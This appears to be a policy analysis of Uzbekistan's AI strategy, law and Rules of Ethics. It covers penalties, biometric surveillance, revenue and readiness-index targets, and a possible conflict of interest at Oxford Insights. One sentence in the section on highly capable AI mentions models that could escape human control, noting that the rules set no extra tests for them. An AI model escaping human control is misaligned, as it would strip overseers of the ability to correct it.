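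Sources disagree about whether offenders can also be jailed. Asia-Plus' *Uzbekistan to penalize abuse of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), written when the Senate approved the bill, mentions administrative arrest of up to 15 days. Rajabbayeva's *Uzbekistan Enacts Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists arrest as an alternative to the fine in the signed law. The two ministries' accounts list only the fine and confiscation. These accounts are more likely to be right, since a ministry announcing new penalties would hardly leave out detention, but the disagreement isn't settled.

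It is even less certain whether the law requires labels on AI content. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan develops draft law on artificial intelligence regulation* reports that the deputies' original bill required them on information resources made with AI, and Asia-Plus still described labelling as mandatory at the Senate stage. None of the three accounts of the signed law mentions labelling. This is weak evidence that parliament dropped the requirement, because short summaries of the law's "general principles" could easily omit it. Even if the requirement survived, the reported penalty covers only personal data, so it would not apply to an unlabelled AI video of an invented person.

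Since 2021 Uzbekistan has required companies to store citizens' personal data on servers inside the country. In August 2026 the authorities approved 49 states and territories where companies may store and process this data, according to nuz.uz's *Узбекистан утвердил список из 49 стран, где разрешено хранить персональные данные граждан* (2026). This should make it easier for local firms to use foreign AI services, most of which run in data centres abroad. It will also give Uzbek regulators less direct control over the data.

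### The Rules of Ethics

The Rules of Ethics for creating, introducing and using AI-based solutions took effect on 17 June 2026. The Ministry of Justice registered them on 14 March as No. 3787, a step that ministerial orders need before they can bind the public. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the duties in the rules as binding on developers, implementers and users.

The Ministry agreed on the text with the Supreme Court, the Interior Ministry, the State Security Service and two other agencies, according to UzA's *Algoritm maslahat beradi, qarorni inson chiqaradi* (2026). Seven of the rules' eight principles require AI to be lawful, understandable, open, fair, and reliable and secure, to protect data, and to have someone who supervises it and answers for it.

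The other principle gives priority to the interests of individuals, society, the state and the environment. The published accounts don't specify whether the interests of individuals or the state prevail when they conflict, as they might over police surveillance.

According to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan introduces ethical guidelines for AI use* (2026), developers and operators must prevent bias, protect personal data, keep their software secure, publish user guidelines, and explain what a system can do and where it may fail. They must also ensure that people make the final decisions. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Approves Ethical Standards for AI Use* adds that users must learn that the system can be wrong and that its results serve only as recommendations or reference information.

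The rules extend the law's limit on automated decisions to health care, including diagnosis and the choice of treatment. This affects one of the priority projects that the Cabinet approved in July 2025, a digital medical assistant that, according to Yuz.uz, should "automate clinical decision-making". Under the rules, the assistant can suggest a diagnosis, but a doctor has to make it.

Other duties will be difficult to follow. Developers must keep their algorithms transparent and explainable, but nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer. An Uzbek company that builds a service on a foreign model often doesn't know what data the model was trained on. According to UzA, the rule on human decisions covers all decisions made through AI. Taken literally, this would prevent banks from automatically blocking suspicious card payments, although fraud prevention is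 one of the strategy's priorities and must happen within seconds to work. Regulators will presumably read the rule more narrowly.

Enforcement is the main weakness. The published accounts of the rules mention no penalty and no body that handles complaints. The new fine covers unlawful use of personal data, so it wouldn't apply to a company that only hides its system's error rate, though other laws might. The Ministry wrote the rules and is the natural candidate to enforce them, but its minister is also personally accountable for spreading AI through the economy, which would give the Ministry a reason to be lenient.

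The government's AI portal also hosts a non-binding document, *Recommendations for ethics in the use of artificial intelligence technologies*, for regulators, developers and users. Its principles include proportionality, which means that a system should be no more intrusive than its purpose requires. The eight binding principles do not include this one.

### Cameras and biometrics

That omission matters most for uses of AI that the strategy promotes. It proposes biometric identification in schools to monitor attendance and keep pupils safe. It also proposes that shops identify customers by camera, analyse their behaviour and track what they buy.

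The new rules don't seem to require a school that takes attendance by face recognition to give a reason for collecting images of children's faces when a paper register would do. The school could comply with nearly all of the rules by telling parents how the system works, storing the images securely and letting a teacher correct mistakes. Uzbekistan's 2019 personal data law requires consent for biometric identification, with exceptions, but parents may find it hard to refuse a system that the whole school uses.

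Consent is a bigger obstacle for shops. A customer who walks past a camera hasn't clearly consented, so a shop that matches faces to purchases could face the new fine. The limit on automated decisions doesn't protect shoppers, because a shop that studies their habits makes no legal decision about them.

The possible harm is greater in the UzFace trial at Tashkent's railway stations. Even an accurate system makes many mistakes when it scans a crowd. If 50,000 people passed through in a day and the system wrongly matched one in 1,000 to a wanted person, the police would get 50 false alarms. The rules require a human to check such matches before acting on them, which should prevent some wrongful detentions. They do much less about the scanning itself, which records the movements of everyone who enters.

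Officials are extending this kind of monitoring to the streets. *В Узбекистане городские камеры начнут анализировать происходящее с помощью ИИ* (nuz.uz, 2026) reports that plans to use AI to analyse street-camera data in the cities of Andijan and Shahrikhan and in Andijan district were announced at a meeting in September 2026. The threat to privacy depends on whether the software only counts cars, which is fairly harmless, or follows named people across a city.

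UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its 193 member states approved, says governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. It isn't legally binding, and the published accounts of Uzbekistan's rules mention no equivalent ban.

### Is regulation keeping up?

Critics argue that Uzbekistan is digitalising faster than it regulates, and the order of events supports this view. The strategy endorsed biometric checks in schools in 2024, and the Cabinet approved the station trial in July 2025. The law followed six months later and the ethical rules almost a year later.

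Some of the concern comes from inside the state. In *Legal Evolution of Human Rights Protection in Uzbekistan Amid Digital Transformation* (2025), Akmal Saidov, a senior lawmaker who also heads the National Human Rights Centre, called regulating AI and big data crucial. On 30 November 2026, when both the law and the rules were in force, his centre held a round table with Russian experts. Participants said Uzbekistan and Russia needed better legal safeguards against discrimination by AI, unlawful use of personal data and unjustified limits on rights, according to UzA's *Sunʼiy intellektni qöllaş jarayonida şaxsning huquq va erkinliklari himoyasi* (2026).

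Both sides also wanted closer cooperation on regulating AI. Russia is a poor model for the use of cameras, because in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom the police had tracked down with face recognition in the Moscow metro.

The government responds that the essential safeguards now exist. UzA's October article describes the legal basis as solid and still growing, and argues that the country should now ask how to use AI responsibly rather than whether to use it. The ban on purely automated decisions is a real safeguard that many countries lack. But the government's case would be stronger if it could point to a fine, a rejected system or a successful complaint.

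International organisations have offered to help with the next steps. UNESCO's readiness assessment uses a long set of questions to examine a country's laws, society, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Unlike the readiness index, it doesn't rank countries. Its legal questions cover subjects such as data protection, public procurement and due process, so they could reveal gaps that a count of new laws would miss.

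*Adoption of AI in the Private Sector in Uzbekistan* (2026), published by the UN Development Programme (UNDP) as part of a joint project with the Ministry of Economy and Finance, lists regulatory obstacles among the difficulties firms face. UNDP has also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. A sandbox would suit Uzbekistan's vague rules quite well, because officials could work out what "explainable" means for a medical or banking system before requiring it of everyone. It would need a supervisor with no stake in the products, which would be a problem for the AI Center because it can own shares in startups.

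### Highly capable AI

The strategy, the law and the Rules of Ethics do not appear to deal specifically with risks from highly capable AI, such as models that could help someone build a biological weapon or that could escape human control. The general duties to keep systems secure and prevent illegal use would still apply to such models, but the published rules set no extra tests for more powerful ones. Uzbekistan is unlikely to train a highly capable model soon because its main computing cluster is far too small, though it could import one.

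## Whether the targets for revenue, public services and ranking are within reach

By late 2026 Uzbekistan ranked 62nd in the readiness index, ahead of its interim target for 2028. Sales of AI software and services were well short of the $200 million target for 2026. That year's main official progress reports gave no figure for the share of portal services that use AI.

### Revenue

Sales must grow by about 130% a year to get from $10 million to $1.5 billion in six years. In November 2026 the minister told parliament that IT Park's AI companies had provided services worth 895 billion soums and had exports of $75 million, UzA reports. At about 12,000 soums to the dollar, the services were also worth roughly $75 million. It is unclear whether that figure includes the exports.

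| | If services include exports | If exports are extra |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $75 million | $150 million |
| Share of the 2026 interim target | 38% | 75% |
| Yearly growth needed to reach $1.5 billion in 2030 | 111% | 78% |

The lower total is more likely. In August officials forecast 2 trillion soums (about $165 million) of services and $160 million of exports for the whole year, according to UzA. The services and export figures are nearly equal in both that forecast and the November report, which would be a strange coincidence if they covered separate sales. Either officials are reporting the same sales in two currencies, or these companies export almost everything they sell.

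UzA's account of the minister's report doesn't give the period his figures cover. They are a little under half of the August forecast, so they may cover only the first half of the year. In that case, sales for all of 2026 could reach about $150 million, or $300 million if exports are not already included. If the figures run to October or November, the companies will miss the forecast by a wide margin.

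Even at $75 million, sales have grown by more than 170% a year if the $10 million baseline refers to 2024. Steady growth of 130% a year would have brought them to only $53 million by now. Sales are behind the interim target because the strategy expected the steepest growth in the first two years. But such rates are much easier to achieve from a base of $10 million, when a few new exporters can double the total.

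Value added in Uzbekistan's wider digital sector grew by an average of 24.8% a year over the past five years, according to the president's office. At that rate, $75 million would become about $180 million by 2030.

AI accounts for only 7% of the services that IT Park companies provide, and the government wants at least 50%, according to UzA's *Sunʼiy intellekt yönalişida 5 milliard dollarlik loyihalar amalga oşiriladi* (2026). If the 7% and the 895 billion soums of AI services cover the same period, IT Park companies provided services worth a little over $1 billion in total. Even if half of that were AI, it would be only about a third of the $1.5 billion target, so reaching the target with a 50% share would also require their total services to nearly triple.

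Most of the new customers would have to be abroad. *Mirziyoyev Seeks $20 Billion for Uzbekistan's Tech Sector* (Jalolova, 2026) reports that Uzbekistan imports about $100 million of software a year, so replacing all of it with Uzbek AI products would cover only a fifteenth of the revenue target. In May officials proposed that state enterprises and banks should need approval to import IT services and should order from IT Park companies. This would raise domestic sales, but some of those buyers could end up paying more for worse software.

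The government does not appear to have published a definition of AI revenue, and a broad one could also close much of the gap. For example, Uzum, an Uzbek online shopping and payments group, uses AI to recommend products and assess credit risk. A broad definition could include everything it sells through those systems, though a narrow one would exclude its sales. UNDP already describes Uzum's $70 million funding round in 2025 as a milestone in private AI investment.

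In October 2025 the President of Uzbekistan's office gave a much larger figure, putting the country's AI potential at about $10 billion and citing unnamed "foreign experts". The president was more specific in June 2026, when he told an investment forum that foreign experts, again unnamed, expected AI to create at least $10 billion of added value over five years, according to UzA's *O‘zbekiston xalqaro raqamli texnologiyalar markazi tashkil etilmoqda* (2026). Added value could include savings at factories and banks that use AI but don't sell it, so the forecast is little help in judging whether Uzbek companies can sell $1.5 billion worth of AI.

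### More AI companies, small sales

IT Park had 240 AI companies in November 2026, nearly five times the 2030 target of 50. That target was very easy to meet because it required only 40 more companies in six years, and 60 to 70 companies of all kinds join IT Park every month.

The new companies are mostly small or do little AI work. Using the lower total, their sales average about $310,000 each. To meet the strategy's 2030 targets, the average would have to be $30 million if all the AI revenue came from 50 IT Park companies, or over $6 million if it came from 240 companies.

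A company counts as a resident once it registers, whether or not it has customers. It is unclear how much AI work a company must do to count as an AI resident. UNDP found just over 60 AI startups in the country. Its count probably excludes many outsourcing firms, but the difference between the two counts suggests that IT Park uses the AI label broadly.

New tax rules could make the label more attractive. The government plans to limit tax breaks in Tashkent and the regional capitals to exporters, according to UzA's *Kompaniyasini çekka va olis tumanlarda joylaştirgan "IT-Park" rezidentlari barça soliqlardan ozod etiladi* (2026). AI companies in robotics, mechatronics (combined mechanical and electronic engineering) and autonomous control would keep their breaks until 2040 even if they export nothing. They would also get free use of a supercomputer for six months. A Tashkent firm that sells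 only to local customers would therefore have a strong reason to present itself as a robotics company.

### AI on the public services portal

The interim target for 2026 is to use AI in 1% of the portal's services. This is low enough that it may well have been met, but no published figure confirms it. Official accounts of the president's briefings in May and August and of the minister's report in November don't give the current share.

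The result will depend on what counts as an AI-based service. If the Ministry adds a chatbot that helps people find the right form, it could count the chatbot as one service or count every service that people reach through it. The second method could raise the share from almost nothing to 100% in a day without changing how officials handle applications. The share also doesn't reflect how many people use each service, though AI in the portal's ten most popular services could help far more people than AI in a hundred obscure ones.

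### Projects begun and projects finished

The Cabinet's list of July 2025 contained 86 priority projects. Officials have since given several other counts:

| Date | Number | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 30 | Pilots carried out |
| May 2026 | About 100 | "Practical projects" under way |
| May 2026 | More than 200 | Pilots launched |
| November 2026 | More than 100 | Work begun with money from the Reconstruction and Development Fund |

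None of these counts shows how many systems are finished and in regular use. The strategy's target is 57 projects "implemented" by the end of 2026, which Uzbekistan has met only if "implemented" includes projects still under way. The October 2025 decree's goal of 100 projects is ambiguous in the same way. In May the president's office reported about 100 projects under way, but in August the president's briefing called for more than 100 within the year, so officials are probably using more than one definition.

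Much of the work on the July 2025 list is at an early stage. Of the six examples that Yuz.uz gives, three are pilots, including one that uses satellite images to find good sites for solar panels. The other three involve developing software, such as a program that looks for tumours and inflammation in CT scans and X-rays. A hospital would still have to test such a program on its own patients before relying on it.

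In November parliamentary deputies recommended opening a single register of AI software on ai.gov.uz by 1 February 2027, with a live link to the state procurement portal. If the register is public, it could make progress easier to follow by showing which AI products state bodies buy.

The most concrete result so far comes from Concentrator No. 3, a copper plant at the Almalyk Mining and Metallurgical Complex. According to the president's office, an AI system that analyses production there in real time cut energy use by 10% and production costs by 15%, and raised labour productivity by 10%. The office doesn't say who measured these changes or what period they were compared with.

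The figures are hard to reconcile without more detail. If they are all per tonne of output, energy costs fell by about 10% and labour costs by about 9%, assuming steady prices and wages. For total costs to fall by 15%, other costs, such as chemicals and repairs, must have fallen by more than 15%. That could happen if the plant also began to run closer to full capacity, but then AI may not account for the whole saving. An independent audit could settle this fairly easily, because a copper plant already meters its electricity and weighs its ore.

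### The readiness index

The index combines indicators into a score out of 100. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three groups (government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure) and covered 188 countries, according to the Tashkent Times. In 2025 Oxford Insights rebuilt it with 69 indicators in six groups, or pillars, for 195 countries. ComplexDiscovery reports that the index now mainly assesses how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, whereas earlier editions assessed how prepared it was to use AI in public services.

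Uzbekistan ranked 87th in 2023, 70th in 2024 and 62nd in 2025, according to Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (2025). The biggest jump came in 2024, when the government adopted the strategy. This probably helped, because formal plans raise a country's score in the index. Some of the later rise may come from the index's new method. Uzbekistan's score rose only from 53.45 in 2024 to 54.7 in 2025, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

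The pillar scores show a large gap between plans and capacity. Ismailov (2026), in *Uzbekistan improves position in Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, gives these:

| Pillar | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 88.50 |
| Governance | 79.13 |
| Public sector adoption | 64.42 |
| AI infrastructure | 45.87 |
| Resilience | 39.61 |
| Development and diffusion | 38.75 |

Press reports differ on some of the numbers. Eurasia Magazine's *Uzbekistan improves its ranking in global government AI readiness index* (2026) gives 80.5 for policy, which would still be the highest of the six pillars. The overall score of 54.7 is below the pillars' simple average of about 59, so the index must give extra weight to some of the areas where Uzbekistan is weak. More policy documents would therefore add little to the overall score.

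Uzbekistan would need roughly four or five more points to reach the top 50 if other countries' scores stayed the same. Türkiye, which is close to that level, scored 58.91, according to The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*. But other countries will improve too. Kazakhstan scored 56.70 in 2025 and overtook Uzbekistan, which had ranked first in Central Asia in 2024.

Of the three headline targets, the ranking looks the easiest to reach. Uzbekistan has four years left, and the 2025 edition of the ranking came out before the state's GPU cluster, the law of January 2026 and the Rules of Ethics, all of which could improve its scores.

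### Oxford Insights as adviser

Oxford Insights has also worked with the Uzbek government since 2024. Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026) lists the results of a 2024–2026 programme, which include documents on AI in the public sector, ethics, procurement, data exchange and regulation. The consultancy also assessed the country's AI potential and recommended ways to use AI in government. Rakhmonova's *AI capacity has increased* reports that the minister met the consultancy's chief executive, Richard Stirling, in 2026 to discuss the next stage and a possible local office.

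The company that scores Uzbekistan also helps its government do the kind of work that earns points, which is a conflict of interest. Even if the company scores every country honestly, its advice can steer a client towards whatever the index measures. A government could then climb the ranking faster than its public services improve. Uzbekistan's very high score for policy and much lower score for infrastructure fit that pattern, but the gap may also exist because the government found it quicker to write documents than to buy computers.

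There is no evidence that Oxford Insights raised Uzbekistan's scores as a favour. Kazakhstan overtook Uzbekistan during the programme, which would be odd if the consultancy were protecting its client's position. The official Uzbek accounts don't describe how the consultancy separates its advice from its scoring, which matters a great deal for how far the rank can be trusted.

### Outside assessments

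UNDP's study of the private sector, published in February 2026, relies on documents, a survey and 14 interviews with officials, universities, investors and startups. Fourteen interviews can identify problems but can't show how common they are. Two ministries supported the work, so the study isn't fully independent, although it is still quite critical.

The study sorts the obstacles for small and medium-sized firms into finance, infrastructure, skills and regulation. The problems it describes with computing power and data are much the same as those officials acknowledge, though UNDP did its research before the July cluster opened. UNDP also reports that employers often retrain junior staff for months before they become productive, and that many business leaders know too little about AI to want it.

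Its findings on finance are the most useful for judging the revenue target. Uzbek law doesn't recognise two standard ways of investing in young companies: convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and SAFEs, which give an investor the right to shares later. Banks usually want collateral, and software startups have little. Parliament could fix the legal gap without spending much.

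UNDP estimates that investors put about $50 million of venture capital into Uzbek AI in 2024, compared with $800 million in Türkiye. Even the $50 million may overstate the money available to AI startups. The study puts all early-stage funding in Uzbekistan that year at $69.5 million, of which Uzum raised $52 million. That left $17.5 million for all other companies, so if the figures are comparable, most of the AI money went to Uzum.

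*Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Uzbekistan* (2025), from the Center for Policy Research and Outreach at Westminster International University in Tashkent, reaches similar conclusions. It compares Uzbekistan's plans with foreign strategies and with the country's own institutions, and identifies skills shortages, infrastructure gaps, and legal and ethical concerns such as data governance.

Use of AI is also low. Microsoft estimated that 7.2% of working-age people in Uzbekistan used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17.8% worldwide, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Uzbekistan AI* (2026). Use was growing rapidly, but local companies still have a fairly small home market for testing products before trying to sell them abroad.

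The same article calls Uzbekistan an emerging AI ecosystem rather than a mature AI economy. It notes that domestic AI products earn far less than the country's traditional IT exports, and that many of the visible projects are at an early stage. One of its examples, Repli AI, makes software that answers customers on Instagram, Telegram and WhatsApp. In March 2026 the startup received $375,000 in cloud credits from Microsoft and Google.

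Optimists can point to the speed of change. StartupBlink, which ranks startup ecosystems, placed Uzbekistan 79th in 2026, and the country's score rose faster over the year than any other's. Y Combinator, a leading American startup accelerator, has accepted four startups with founders from Uzbekistan. The country's IT companies already sell to clients in North America and Europe, and offering an AI product to an existing client is much easier than finding a new one. If even a few of these companies grow as quickly as successful AI startups elsewhere, the revenue forecast could rise sharply.

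In December the president announced that digital employment had reached 300,000, four years ahead of schedule. That total almost certainly includes self-employed people, since his office's figures from May count 181,000 of them alongside 108,800 employees. Many of the self-employed may earn a good living, but the total doesn't mean that companies have created 300,000 jobs.

At the same meeting, investors including the telecoms group VEON, Yandex and Saudi Arabia's Vision Invest presented proposals worth $14 billion. Some of these may never become contracts. Data centres alone would also do little for the $1.5 billion target, because a foreign company could use one for its own servers and customers without buying any Uzbek software.
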